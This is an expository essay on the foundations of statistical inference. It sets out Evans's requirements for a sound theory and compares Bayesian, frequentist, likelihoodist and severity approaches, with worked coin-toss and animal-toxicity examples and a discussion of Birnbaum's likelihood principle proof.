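# What a sound theory of statistical reasoning requires: choosing models, eliciting priors and checking both

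## What goes into a statistical analysis, and what comes out?

Statistics is the study of how to learn from data that do not settle a question outright. A criminologist who counts reoffenders or a pharmacologist who counts dead animals wants to know about something nobody can observe directly, such as a rate in a whole population. Their conclusions depend on the data, the assumptions they choose, and the rules they use to reason from both. Statisticians have disagreed about those assumptions and rules for about a century. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (Evans, 2019) points out that widely used approaches can still give contradictory answers in simple problems. Michael Evans, a statistician at the University of Toronto, and various co-authors have drawn up the most explicit list of what a sound theory must provide.

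That list starts from the view in *Statistical Reasoning* (Al-Labadi, Baskurt and Evans, 2018) that the purpose of statistics is to answer two questions about an unknown quantity. The first, estimation, is what the quantity's value is and how accurately we know it. The second, hypothesis assessment, is whether there is evidence for or against a proposed value, and how strong that evidence is.

One experiment can involve both estimation and hypothesis assessment. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (Evans and Zheng, 2026) describes a particle detector whose counts come partly from background noise and perhaps partly from a new particle. The estimation question is how many new particles appear on average in a given period, and the hypothesis assessment question is whether that average is zero, meaning that there is no new particle. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (Evans,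 2024) includes prediction in the same scheme, since the unknown quantity may be a value that some process has yet to produce.

Neither question is about what anyone should do. A regulator might ban a chemical on weak evidence because wrongly allowing it would kill people. Decision theory handles such choices by adding a loss, a number for how bad each possible error would be. Evans holds that a scientist should first state what the evidence indicates, and then justify any action that goes against it.

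### Twenty animals and a toxin

*Bayesian Methods in Practice* (Racine, Grieve and colleagues, 1986), a paper on statistics in the pharmaceutical industry, includes a small data set that illustrates both questions. Experimenters gave a toxin to four groups of five animals, with a different dose for each group, and counted the deaths. Al-Labadi and colleagues work through the data in detail.

| Log-dose | Dose (g/ml) | Animals | Deaths |
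|---|---|---|---|
| −0.86 | 0.42 | 5 | 0 |
| −0.30 | 0.74 | 5 | 1 |
| −0.05 | 0.95 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.73 | 2.08 | 5 | 5 |

Deaths rise with the dose, but five animals are very few. One death in five could easily come from a true death rate of 10%, and almost as easily from one of 40%. To get further, the analyst has to assume something about how the four death rates hang together, and the usual assumption here is the logistic model. Write $x$ for the log-dose and $p(x)$ for the probability that an animal dies at that dose. Then

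$$p(x) = \frac{e^{\beta_1 + \beta_2 x}}{1 + e^{\beta_1 + \beta_2 x}}.$$

The formula starts with a straight line in the log-dose, with intercept $\beta_1$ and slope $\beta_2$. The line is unbounded, so the formula bends it into an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, as a probability must. With an intercept of 1 and a slope of 8, for example, the chances of death at the four doses are about 0.3%, 20%, 65% and 99.9%. The model also treats the animals as independent, so whether one dies makes no difference to the chances of the next.

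The first question is how to estimate the intercept and slope, whose true values are unknown. The second is whether the hypothesis $\beta_2 = 0$ is true. If the slope is zero, $x$ drops out of the formula and, within this model, the probability of death is the same at every dose, though the toxin could still be harmful.

### The vocabulary, on a coin

The remaining terms are easier to learn with a coin, because two unknown numbers are awkward to follow by hand. Suppose a coin is either fair or a trick coin that lands heads three-quarters of the time. Someone tosses it five times and gets four heads. The example adapts one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014), in which a student tries to tell by taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first.

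A *statistical model* is a set of probability distributions for the data. The analyst assumes that one of them produced the observed data. The *parameter* is the label that identifies each distribution. Here it is the chance of heads, $\theta$, and the model has two members, $\theta = 1/2$ and $\theta = 3/4$. In the toxicity experiment the parameter is the pair $(\beta_1, \beta_2)$, and the model has infinitely many members.

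The order of the five tosses does not help us learn about $\theta$, because under either value of $\theta$ all sequences with four heads are equally probable. The number of heads is therefore the *minimal sufficient statistic*, the shortest summary of the data that keeps all the information about the parameter under the model. For the toxin, as Al-Labadi and colleagues note, this statistic is the four death counts (0, 1, 3, 5); which animals in a group died is irrelevant.

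The next table gives the probability of each possible number of heads. The last column needs a prior, which comes in a moment.

| Heads in five tosses | If $\theta = 1/2$ | If $\theta = 3/4$ | Prior predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.156 | 0.015 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.088 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 0.264 | 0.296 |
| 4 | 0.156 | 0.396 | 0.236 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.237 | 0.100 |

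The numbers in each column form a probability distribution, so they add up to one, apart from rounding. The row for four heads shows the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed data as a function of the parameter $\theta$. It is 0.156 at $\theta = 1/2$ and 0.396 at $\theta = 3/4$. These two values need not add up to one, and they are not the probabilities that the coin is fair or a trick coin.

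The toxicity data also have a likelihood. An intercept of 1 and a slope of 8 give the observed death counts a probability of about 0.14. With a zero slope, the death rate is the same at every dose, and even the best-fitting rate, 9 in 20, gives the counts a probability of only about 0.00005. This comparison overstates the case for the first pair of values a little, because one can pick a slope of 8 only after seeing the data.

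To speak of the probability that the coin is fair, the analyst has to add something. A *prior* is a probability distribution over the parameter that states belief about its true value before the data are seen. Say the analyst thinks a fair coin twice as probable as a trick one, so that the prior probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. (For the toxin, the prior has to cover every intercept and slope, which takes more work and some help from an expert.)

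Model and prior together imply probabilities for the data before anyone tosses anything. For four heads the calculation is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.156 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.396 = 0.236.$$

Doing this for every possible result gives the *prior predictive distribution*, the last column of the table. The entry for the observed result, 0.236, is the *marginal likelihood*.

Conditioning on the data then turns the prior into the *posterior*, the distribution of the parameter once the data are in. Bayes' theorem gives the rule: multiply the prior probability of each value by its likelihood and divide by the marginal likelihood. In symbols, with $\pi$ for the prior, $f_\theta(x)$ for the probability of data $x$ and $m(x)$ for the marginal likelihood,

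$$\pi(\theta \mid x) = \frac{\pi(\theta)\, f_\theta(x)}{m(x)}.$$

The trick coin goes from a probability of 0.33 to one of 0.56, and the fair coin from 0.67 to 0.44.

The *Bayes factor*, the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, expresses the same change in odds. The odds on the trick coin were 1 to 2 beforehand and are about 1.27 to 1 afterwards, so the Bayes factor is about 2.5. With only two candidate values, this is the ratio of their likelihoods, 0.396 to 0.156, and the prior cancels out, but in general the prior does affect the Bayes factor. Suppose the rival to the fair coin is a coin about which the analyst knows nothing, with a uniform prior over every chance of heads from 0 to 1. Under this prior, which Al-Labadi and colleagues use for a tossed tack, each of the six possible numbers of heads has a prior predictive probability of 1/6. The Bayes factor for two models is the ratio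 of their marginal likelihoods, here 0.167 to 0.156, or 1.07, so four heads in five now barely distinguish the rivals. Some values of $\theta$ in the larger model fit the data very well, but the marginal likelihood averages over all of them, including the many that fit badly.

The last term, *p-value*, doesn't require a prior. It is the probability, under a specified model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. This paraphrases the American Statistical Association (ASA) definition, which Etz quotes in full in *What does the ASA statement on p-values mean for psychology?* If the coin is fair, the probability of four or more heads is 0.156 + 0.031, so the p-value is 0.19. Someone who considers many tails as extreme as many heads would also count zero heads and one head, and get 0.38.

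People often misread the p-value as the probability that the hypothesis is true. The ASA warns against this in one of the six principles listed in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016). In the coin example, the p-value for a fair coin is 0.19, while the posterior probability that the coin is fair is 0.44. An analyst who began 90% sure that the coin was fair would end up 78% sure, but the p-value would still be 0.19.

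### Premises and rules

Al-Labadi and colleagues compare a statistical analysis to a logical argument. The *ingredients*, meaning everything the analyst adds to the data, correspond to the premises, and the theory of inference gives the rules for reaching a conclusion from them. Besides the model and the prior, Evans counts a third ingredient, the *difference that matters* ($\delta$), which is the smallest difference in the quantity of interest that has practical importance. For example, the difference between a 0.5 and a 0.5001 chance of heads would matter to hardly anyone betting on a coin.

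Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid but unsound. Statistical arguments can also be valid but unsound. Suppose the coin's real chance of heads is 0.9, and 100 tosses give 90 heads. An analyst whose model allows only 1/2 and 3/4, and who applies Bayes' theorem correctly, will get odds of more than three trillion to one in favor of 3/4. This answer is wrong because the model left out the true value, and more tosses would make the analyst more confident in it.

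Evans wants to keep the two kinds of fault separate, as logicians do. The rules of inference should not change to suit the ingredients, and someone applying the rules takes the ingredients as true for the time being. The analyst should address doubts about the ingredients in a separate step before the inference.

The comparison also bears on the problem of induction, which is how a finite set of observations can justify a general conclusion that goes beyond them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reading of Bayesian statistics in which the inference doesn't have to do this. If the prior and the likelihoods are premises, the posterior follows from them and the data by the probability rules alone, just as 0.56 followed for the trick coin. The premises themselves still go beyond the data.

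The analogy with logic is loose in one respect. Logicians call an argument sound only if its premises are true, and Evans grants that it is reasonable to regard the chosen ingredients as never strictly correct, which would make every statistical argument unsound. The working standard is weaker and accepts the ingredients unless properly collected data contradict them. Applying it requires an account of how data can contradict a model or a prior, a problem with no real counterpart in textbook logic.

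### Three schools

The main schools of statistics also disagree about what, if anything, to add to the model and the observed data, which Evans and Zheng together call an "inference base".

Frequentists use no prior, and they assign probabilities to possible data but not to hypotheses. They judge a method by how often it would lead to error in repeated use, and they typically report p-values or confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in 95% of repetitions.

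Bayesians add a prior because they take probability to measure degree of belief, which lets them assign probabilities to hypotheses. They condition on the data actually observed and draw their conclusions from the posterior, or from how it differs from the prior.

Likelihoodists, such as the statisticians Anthony Edwards and Richard Royall, use neither a prior nor imagined repetitions, and hold that the likelihood contains all the evidence the data give about the parameter. They report how strongly the data support one value over another. For example, four heads in five tosses favour a heads probability of 3/4 over 1/2 by a factor of 2.5.

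## What must a theory of statistical reasoning provide?

Frequentists, Bayesians and likelihoodists add different things to the data, and each school can point to something the others lack. To choose between them, one must first decide what a theory of statistics should provide. Evans and his co-authors answer with a list of requirements. Evans calls the list partial, and it changes a little from paper to paper, but five requirements recur, along with a sixth that the authors admit they do not meet.

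### Evans's list

The first requirement is to use as few ingredients as possible. Any part of a conclusion that doesn't come from the data comes from the analyst's choices, so each extra ingredient is another possible source of error. Al-Labadi and colleagues would prefer a theory that needed only the data, but they doubt that one is possible and invite anyone to measure evidence with less than a model and a prior.

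Likelihoodists think statistical reasoning can do without a prior. Royall's version keeps every parameter value whose likelihood is at least some fraction of the maximum, but the fraction is hard to choose. Royall set benchmarks by drawing balls from urns: three white balls in a row favour an all-white urn over a half-white one by a factor of 8, which he called fairly strong evidence. Evans and Zheng see no reason to apply a standard based on urns to every other problem. They think a prior supplies a natural dividing line between values whose probability the data raised and those whose probability the data lowered.

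Second, properly collected data must be able to contradict every ingredient. The analyst chooses both the model and the prior, so the common objection that priors are subjective applies equally to models. Evans accepts the objection in both cases, but replies that the analyst does not choose the data, so a choice that the data could have contradicted but did not is better supported than an untested opinion.

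This requirement is harder to apply than it looks because, as Evans (2026) warns in the lecture notes *Theory of Statistical Inference*, enough data would contradict any model. It is more useful to find out whether a model is wrong in a way that undermines the conclusion. For example, the true curve relating dose to death is surely not exactly logistic, but a slight departure from that shape would hardly affect the conclusion that deaths rise with the dose.

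Third, the analyst must be able to measure and control bias, because a model and prior can pass every check and still make one answer likely in advance. A trick coin gives three heads or fewer in five tosses 37% of the time, and any such result raises the probability that the coin is fair. Someone who hoped to find the coin fair would therefore have a 37% chance of getting evidence for it even if it wasn't. Evans wants the analyst to calculate the chance of such misleading results before collecting data, and then to collect enough to make that chance small.

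Fourth, the prior should come from elicitation, a stated procedure for turning an expert's knowledge into probabilities, so that anyone can see why the analyst chose it. Attempting elicitation also tests how well the problem is understood. If a pharmacologist can say nothing about which slopes are plausible, either the problem is poorly understood or the slope has no clear real-world meaning. Al-Labadi and colleagues called elicitation necessary. A year later, Evans no longer made it a condition for the theory to apply, given how people currently choose models.

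In the lecture notes, Evans also objects to two common shortcuts. An *improper prior*, such as one that gives equal weight to every number on an infinite line, has weights that sum to infinity, so it is not a probability distribution and does not express anyone's beliefs. In *empirical Bayes*, the analyst uses the data to pick the prior. Evans argues that the usual rule of conditioning does not justify treating the result as a statement of belief in either case.

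The fifth requirement is that the rules of inference start from a measure of evidence that can favour a claim as well as oppose it. Al-Labadi and colleagues take the reason from logic, where a system that could only show things to be false would be of little use. Once the analyst has accepted the model, one of the values in it must be true, so there is a true value for the evidence to favour.

P-values do not meet this requirement. If a hypothesis is true and its p-value is continuous, a p-value above 0.95 is exactly as probable as one below 0.05, so a high p-value does not indicate that the hypothesis is true. Evans makes a similar complaint about *e-values*, a newer alternative. With an e-value, the analyst in effect bets against the hypothesis, at odds that would bring no profit on average if it were true, and rejects it if the winnings are large. Losing the bet does not show that the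 hypothesis is true.

Al-Labadi and colleagues include a sixth item in their summary, a method for choosing the model. Evans admits to being "somewhat silent" about this, though he calls the model undoubtedly the most important ingredient. In an example from the lecture notes, a physicist wants to know the mass of a neutrino and, since masses cannot be negative, models the measurements with a gamma distribution, a skewed curve over the positive numbers. Evans takes the mass to be the peak of the curve, then asks why it should not be the mean, and whether there is any reason to assume a gamma distribution at all. The peak and the mean are different numbers, and the list includes no rule for choosing between them.

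The difference that matters, $\delta$, is also an awkward fit. It is one of Evans's three ingredients, so the data should be able to contradict it, but a pharmacologist cannot learn from any number of animal deaths how steep a slope must be to matter. Evans points out that all measurements have limited accuracy, which sets a lower bound on $\delta$, but above that bound somebody has to judge what is important. Yet Evans rejects the loss function as an ingredient because it is a judgment that data cannot check.

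### Can inference leave out consequences?

With a loss function, the better decision can go against the evidence. After four heads in five tosses, the probability was 0.56 that the coin was a trick coin and 0.44 that it was fair. If calling a trick coin fair costs \$1 and calling a fair coin a trick costs \$2, the expected loss is 0.56 × \$1 = \$0.56 for calling it fair and 0.44 × \$2 = \$0.88 for calling it a trick. The better decision is to call the coin fair, even though the tosses raised the probability of a trick coin.

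One could check the \$2 cost in other ways, such as asking the owner, but no sequence of heads and tails could show that it should have been \$1. Al-Labadi and colleagues therefore exclude loss functions from statistical inference. Evans adds that people often choose a loss for convenience, as many do when they penalise the square of the error.

Many statisticians have taken the opposite view. The American statistician Leonard Savage (1958), in *Recent Tendencies in the Foundations of Statistics*, described a shift over the preceding decades from the problem of what to say under uncertainty to that of what to do. Jerzy Neyman coined the term "inductive behaviour" for this focus on action in 1938, and Abraham Wald developed the idea into a general theory. For Wald, a statistical method is any rule that assigns an action to each possible data set. Such a rule need not draw a conclusion about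 the world, as the economist Charles Manski (2019) notes in *Remarks on statistical inference for statistical decisions*.

Savage (1972) argued in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, that an assertion is an act, so a theory of decisions also covers what to assert. He considered the objection that some assertions in pure science have no consequences anyone can trace. He agreed that it is hard to say what follows from asserting, for example, that the speed of light is between 2.99 and 3.01 × 10¹⁰ centimetres per second, but thought this no excuse for ignoring the consequences. He also thought that such bare assertions matter less than people suppose, because scientists publish their observations, and readers can respond as if they had made the observations themselves.

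Jack Kiefer (1977), in *The Foundations of Statistics: Are There Any?*, likewise found the usual distinctions between inference and decision either illusory or a result of the difficulty of describing a problem precisely. *Philosophical Foundations of Statistics* (Helland, Hjort and Taraldsen, 2026) still holds that estimates, intervals and tests all require "some decision theory". Ronald Fisher and George Barnard, by contrast, insisted that methods for economic problems do not suit the search for truth. Glenn Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, regarded Savage's kind of analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares a real decision to that of a gambler in a game of pure chance. He thought the analogy was sometimes good but that in other cases a different argument was better.

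A loss function alone does not determine which rule to use. Evans proves in the lectures that, outside trivial cases, no single rule has the smallest expected loss whatever the truth is. In the coin example, the rule "always call it fair" ignores the tosses but is never wrong about a fair coin. Another rule could match that only by calling the coin fair after every result a fair coin can produce. A fair coin can produce every possible result, so this rule would always be wrong about a trick coin. Decision theorists therefore need a further principle for choosing a rule. Wald used *minimax*, which selects the rule whose worst expected loss is smallest, while Savage averaged the losses using personal probabilities.

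Evans has since softened the ban. In *Relative belief inferences from decision theory*, Evans and Jang (2024) show that Evans's inferences also follow from decision theory, either exactly or as a limit, if the loss depends on the prior in a certain way. In the simplest case, the loss for missing the true value is 1 divided by its prior probability, which is 1.5 for a fair coin and 3 for a trick coin. After four heads, the expected loss is about 1.68 for calling the coin fair and 0.66 for calling it a trick, so this rule picks the trick coin, whose probability the data raised.

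Because the prior determines this loss, Evans and Jang count a check on the prior as a check on the loss. It is a weak check on the loss, because data can show that the prior put its weight in the wrong place, but not that errors about improbable values are more serious.

Savage is right that asserting something is an act, but this doesn't imply that what the data indicate depends on the act's consequences, and he didn't think it did. His 1958 address endorses a universal summary of the data, the likelihood or something close to it, which people with different stakes can share. A regulator and a manufacturer will want different things done about a toxin, but they can use the same table of deaths.

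Consequences are harder to keep out of the design of a study. Someone has to decide how many animals to use and how small an effect is worth detecting, and both decisions involve costs. Savage complained that a statistics of assertions seemed to have no place for designing experiments. Evans and Zheng make a place for design by assigning it to Neyman's "behavioristic" approach and inference to the evidential approach.

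### A theory for well-run studies

Evans restricts the theory to studies in which someone has planned the data collection and can gather enough data. The lecture notes say bluntly that if the scientist cannot control the sample size, "that is a defect of the experiment, not the theory". This restriction excludes some cases in which the theory gives embarrassing results. For example, given a single measurement from a bell curve with unknown mean and variance, Evans's method puts the mean at the measured value and the variance at zero, as if repeated measurements would never differ. Evans concedes that one could call this absurd, but says that nobody should judge a theory on such a problem.

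That could let a theory avoid criticism, because any theory looks good if its author can dismiss the problems it gets wrong. Evans also says in the lectures that a theory has failed if it gives clearly bad answers to reasonable problems, so a lot depends on who decides which problems are reasonable.

Evans has a good answer for sample size, because anyone can calculate the bias before seeing the data. In one of his examples, the hypothesis is that a mean is zero, but the true mean is half a standard deviation away. With five measurements, the chance of failing to get evidence against the hypothesis can be as high as 87%, and with 100 measurements it is at most 0.6%. One can therefore know in advance that the smaller study is inadequate, whatever it finds. The toxicity experiment might be inadequate too, since its doses were planned but each group had only five animals.

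The rest of the restriction is harder to accept. Evans also asks for parameters that experts understand well enough to supply a prior, and expects further restrictions to be necessary. Economists cannot rerun a recession, and criminologists can seldom assign sentences at random, but people still want to learn from their data. Evans argues that if no theory works for the best studies, there is little hope of one for the worst, and advises analysts in messier cases to stay close to the ideal and state each compromise openly. This is sensible, but analysts would still not know how much a given compromise weakens the conclusion. The restriction is a fair place to start, though a theory that succeeded within it would still leave much of applied statistics without a foundation.

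### Coherence

Many Bayesians would begin with a different requirement, *coherence*, which means that a person's degrees of belief should agree with the rules of probability. The best-known argument for it, from Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* (written in 1926) and a 1937 paper by Bruno de Finetti, connects belief to betting. Someone who believes a claim to degree 0.6 should regard 60 cents as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays \$1 if the claim is true.

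Now suppose that someone believes to degree 0.6 that a coin is fair, and also to degree 0.6 that it is not. This person will pay 60 cents for a ticket on "fair" and another 60 cents for a ticket on "not fair", \$1.20 in all. Exactly one ticket wins, so the person gets \$1 back and loses 20 cents whatever the coin is like. If the two degrees of belief are $p$ and $q$, the buyer's net result is

$$1 - p - q$$

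in either case. When $p + q$ is more than 1, the buyer is sure to lose. When it is less than 1, the seller is, so a person with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.4 would sell both tickets for 80 cents and then owe \$1. Only beliefs that add up to exactly 1 are safe. Similar bets enforce the other rules of probability, and anyone whose beliefs obey all of them is safe from a guaranteed loss of this kind.

The physicist Richard Cox derived the same rules in 1946 without any betting. He assumed that a single number can express how plausible a claim is. He also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B given A. The plausibility of "A and B and C" must then be the same whichever pair one combines first. Cox showed that one can rescale numbers that meet these conditions so that they behave like probabilities.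 In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern found a counterexample with only finitely many claims, so the derivation needs a further assumption, such as a rich enough supply of claims with different plausibilities.

Savage went further and derived both probabilities and utilities from seven axioms about preferences. In *A Note on Metastatistics* (1977), Lucien Le Cam found this approach too naive for many purposes and suggested that the only relevant precept for inference might be "Do the best you can."

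Coherence is a weak demand. Someone who is 99% sure, for no reason, that every coin in the country is a trick coin can still be coherent, because the rules require beliefs to be consistent with each other but not with the world. This is why Evans, who also treats probability as a measure of belief, wants to check the prior against data.

The betting argument also doesn't establish how beliefs should change with new data. It determines what a person should pay today for a bet that is called off unless certain data appear, but not whether that price should become their new degree of belief once the data appear. Evans treats this step as a separate axiom of inference. The philosopher David Lewis extended the betting argument to cover it, assuming that a bookmaker knows in advance how the person will revise their beliefs.

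### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo is concerned more with how hard people have tried to find out whether they are wrong than with what they believe. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she holds that data are evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe* test, one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were.

Severity can be calculated, for example for the claim that a coin's chance of heads is above 1/2, after four heads in five tosses. If the claim were only just false and the chance were exactly 1/2, the probability of getting fewer than four heads, a worse fit to the claim, would be 0.81. The claim therefore passes with a severity of 0.81. For the stronger claim that the chance of heads is above 3/4, the same calculation gives only 0.37, so the data provide poor grounds for it. The severity of 0.81 is just 1 minus the p-value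 of 0.19, but repeating the calculation for different claims shows how strong a claim the data warrant.

Severity also depends on how the analyst arrived at the result. Suppose the analyst tosses twenty coins five times each and reports only the one with the most heads, which gave four. Even if all twenty coins are fair, there is a 98% chance that at least one gives four heads or more. The severity of the claim that this coin favours heads therefore drops from 0.81 to less than 0.02. If the coins are independent, the Bayes factor of 2.5 for a trick coin over a fair one doesn't change, because it depends only on that coin's tosses.

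Likelihoodists and many Bayesians see nothing wrong with this. They accept the likelihood principle, under which results that did not occur are irrelevant to the evidence. Allan Birnbaum derived it in 1962 from two more widely accepted principles. Mayo thinks that a theory of evidence has to take the search into account. Evans also cares about how often a study would mislead, but uses this to judge the study's design and not to adjust the measure of evidence.

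The philosopher Colin Howson objected that severity leaves out how plausible a claim was before the test. For example, a medical test might catch every case of a disease but give a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. If one person in a thousand has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill. Yet the claim "this person is ill" has passed a test that it would have failed 95% of the time if it were false. Mayo replies that the frequency of a disease in a population doesn't tell us how well anyone has tested a claim about this patient. Her reply seems better for scientific theories than for patients, since nobody draws theories at random from a population with a known share of true ones.

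### Virtues in place of objectivity

Evans calls the ingredients subjective and the data objective. Andrew Gelman and Christian Hennig, in *Beyond Subjective and Objective in Statistics* (2017), argue that statisticians should drop both words, because people mostly use them to praise or dismiss methods. They would replace "objective" with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and "subjective" with awareness of multiple perspectives and awareness of context. Their list of virtues also includes stability, which concerns how much the conclusions change under other reasonable choices. In the toxicity experiment, the analyst could check stability by replacing the logistic curve with another S-shaped curve and seeing whether the estimates change.

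Much of this agrees with Evans. A stated elicitation procedure makes a prior transparent, and checking the ingredients against data supports correspondence to reality. But Gelman and Hennig's virtues come in degrees and can conflict, as consensus and multiple perspectives may. They also don't specify the rules of inference. One analyst could report a p-value for the four heads and another a Bayes factor, and the two could be equally transparent and impartial but still disagree about whether the tosses are evidence of a trick coin.

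| Approach | Demand it treats as basic | What it adds to the model and data |
|---|---|---|
| Evans | A measure of evidence that can favour or oppose a claim, from ingredients the data can contradict | A prior and a difference that matters |
| Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage | Coherence | A prior, and losses or utilities for decisions |
| Wald | The smallest worst-case expected loss | A loss function |
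| Neyman | Error control | A tolerable error rate |
| Mayo | Severity | An account of how the analyst found and tested the claim |
| Royall | Evidence that depends on the likelihood alone | A benchmark for strong evidence |
| Gelman and Hennig | No single demand; a balance of seven virtues | Whatever the analyst can openly justify |

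## Can all the requirements be met at once?

Coherence, severity, error control and the likelihood principle all have able defenders, but some of them conflict, as an example with only a dozen coin tosses shows.

### Twelve tosses and two plans

Someone tosses a coin and gets 9 heads and 3 tails, with a tail on the last toss. Perhaps the plan was to toss 12 times, or perhaps it was to stop at the third tail. A frequentist who suspects that the coin favours heads needs to know which, because the p-value depends on it. With 12 tosses planned, the results at least as extreme are 9 heads or more, and a fair coin gives these with probability

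$$\frac{220 + 66 + 12 + 1}{4096} = \frac{299}{4096} = 0.073.$$

With tossing planned to stop at the third tail, the extreme results are those that take 12 tosses or more. They happen when the first 11 tosses include at most two tails, which has probability

$$\frac{1 + 11 + 55}{2048} = \frac{67}{2048} = 0.033.$$

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the same tosses count as significant under one plan and not under the other.

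If $\theta$ is the chance of heads, the likelihood is $220\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$ under the 12-toss plan and $55\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$ under the third-tail plan. The first is four times the second for every $\theta$, so the factor of four cancels out of Bayes' theorem and any likelihood ratio. For example, the tosses favour a trick coin with a heads probability of 3/4 over a fair one by a factor of 4.8 under both plans. A method that obeys the likelihood principle must therefore draw the same conclusion about $\theta$ from these tosses under either plan.

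Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, discusses a more worrying case. A researcher keeps adding observations until their average lies 1.96 standard errors above zero, the usual mark of significance. Suppose this happens at observation 169. The likelihood is the same as if the researcher had planned 169 observations from the start. Yet this researcher was certain to reach significance eventually, even though the true mean is zero. In Mayo's view, reporting the result as if the sample size had been fixed discards relevant information.

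Bayesians who use Jeffreys priors, a common default, also break the likelihood principle, because the formula for these priors uses the whole model, including the probabilities of results that did not occur. For the coin, the formula gives a different prior for each plan, and the posterior mean of $\theta$ is 0.73 under the 12-toss plan and 0.76 under the third-tail plan. A Bayesian who chooses a prior to represent their beliefs about the coin has no reason to change it with the plan.

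### Birnbaum's proof

Birnbaum's 1962 theorem makes it harder for a frequentist to reject the likelihood principle, because most frequentists accept both of the principles from which the theorem derives it. Birnbaum wrote $\mathrm{Ev}(E, x)$ for the evidence that outcome $x$ of experiment $E$ provides about the parameter, and left open what form this evidence takes. *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem* (Peña and Berger, 2017) states the principles in this notation.

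Under the *sufficiency principle*, two outcomes of the same experiment provide the same evidence if they agree on a sufficient statistic. A sufficient statistic is any summary that keeps all the information about the parameter, even if a shorter summary would also do so.

Under the *conditionality principle*, when an experiment is chosen at random, the evidence from the mixture is the same as the evidence from the experiment actually performed. In an example from the statistician David Cox, someone flips a coin to decide which of two instruments to use. In Mayo's version, one instrument has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 1,000. A reading of 3 would be strong evidence against a true value of zero if it came from the precise instrument (a two-sided p-value of 0.003), and no evidence at all if it came from the other (0.998). Averaging the two p-values gives 0.5, which doesn't describe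 the evidence from either instrument.

To apply Birnbaum's proof to the two plans, let $E_1$ be the 12-toss plan, $E_2$ the third-tail plan, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ the results observed under each.

1. Imagine a mixture $E^*$, in which the flip of a separate fair coin decides between the plans. The result "12-toss plan, 9 heads" has probability $110\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$, half of what it was before, and "third-tail plan, 9 heads" has probability $27.5\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$.
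2. Given that one of these two results occurred, the chance that it was the first is 110/137.5, or 80%, whatever $\theta$ is. Knowing which of them occurred therefore adds nothing about $\theta$, and a summary that merges them is still sufficient. By the sufficiency principle, $\mathrm{Ev}(E^*, (1, x_1)) = \mathrm{Ev}(E^*, (2, x_2))$.
3. By the conditionality principle, $\mathrm{Ev}(E^*, (1, x_1)) = \mathrm{Ev}(E_1, x_1)$ and $\mathrm{Ev}(E^*, (2, x_2)) = \mathrm{Ev}(E_2, x_2)$.
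4. Joining these equalities gives $\mathrm{Ev}(E_1, x_1) = \mathrm{Ev}(E_2, x_2)$.

The same steps work for any two results with proportional likelihoods, so the likelihood principle follows.

P-values for the mixture show the conflict between conditionality and sufficiency. A frequentist who reports the p-value for whichever plan the coin flip selected, 0.073 or 0.033, respects conditionality but treats two results with the same sufficient statistic differently. Reporting the average, 0.053, in both cases respects sufficiency, but the answer then depends partly on a plan that nobody carried out.

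Birnbaum later turned against his own result. Mayo (2014), in *Rejoinder*, recounts that by 1968 he found the likelihood principle plausible only when the parameter has two possible values, and that by 1970 he had rejected it because he thought it permits interpretations of data that are very likely to be seriously misleading. He proposed instead a "confidence concept", which requires that a method rarely find strong evidence for a hypothesis when its rival is true, and find it much more often when the hypothesis is true.

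### The dispute over the proof

Most critics before Mayo restricted one of the premises. James Durbin proposed in 1970 that analysts condition only on what the minimal sufficient statistic records. This blocks the proof, because step 2 discards the label identifying which plan was used, and step 3 then conditions on that label. Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, calls such restrictions logically sound but ad hoc. He also suspects that the irrelevance of stopping rules would still hold under some of them.

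Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, objects to the joining of equalities in step 4. Some relations do not carry over from link to link. The numbers 8 and 72 share a factor, and so do 72 and 9, but 8 and 9 do not. Anyone who insisted on joining such links would have to count all whole numbers above 1 as related, and the relation would then mean nothing. Evans shows that conditionality also fails to carry over, with an experiment that has four outcomes and two possible values of $\theta$:

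| Outcome $(x_1, x_2)$ | If $\theta = 1$ | If $\theta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| (1, 2) | 1/6 | 3/12 |
| (2, 1) | 2/6 | 5/12 |
| (2, 2) | 2/6 | 3/12 |

Here $x_1$ equals 1 a third of the time and $x_2$ equals 1 half the time, whatever $\theta$ is. Statisticians call such a quantity *ancillary*, and either of these can play the part of the coin flip that chose the instrument. Suppose the outcome is (1, 1), which favours $\theta = 1$. A frequentist might assess the reliability of this estimate by conditioning on $x_1 = 1$, in which case the estimate is right half the time when $\theta$ is 1. If they condition on $x_2 = 1$ instead, it is right only a third of the time. Under the general form of the conditionality principle, which covers any ancillary, each of these conditional experiments provides the same evidence as the original experiment. The two must therefore provide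 the same evidence as each other, which Evans thinks few frequentists would accept.

Evans concludes that Birnbaum left out a hypothesis. The likelihood principle follows from sufficiency and conditionality only if one also accepts every equivalence that chains of the two generate. Evans proves that chains of general conditionality alone yield the likelihood principle, so sufficiency is redundant.

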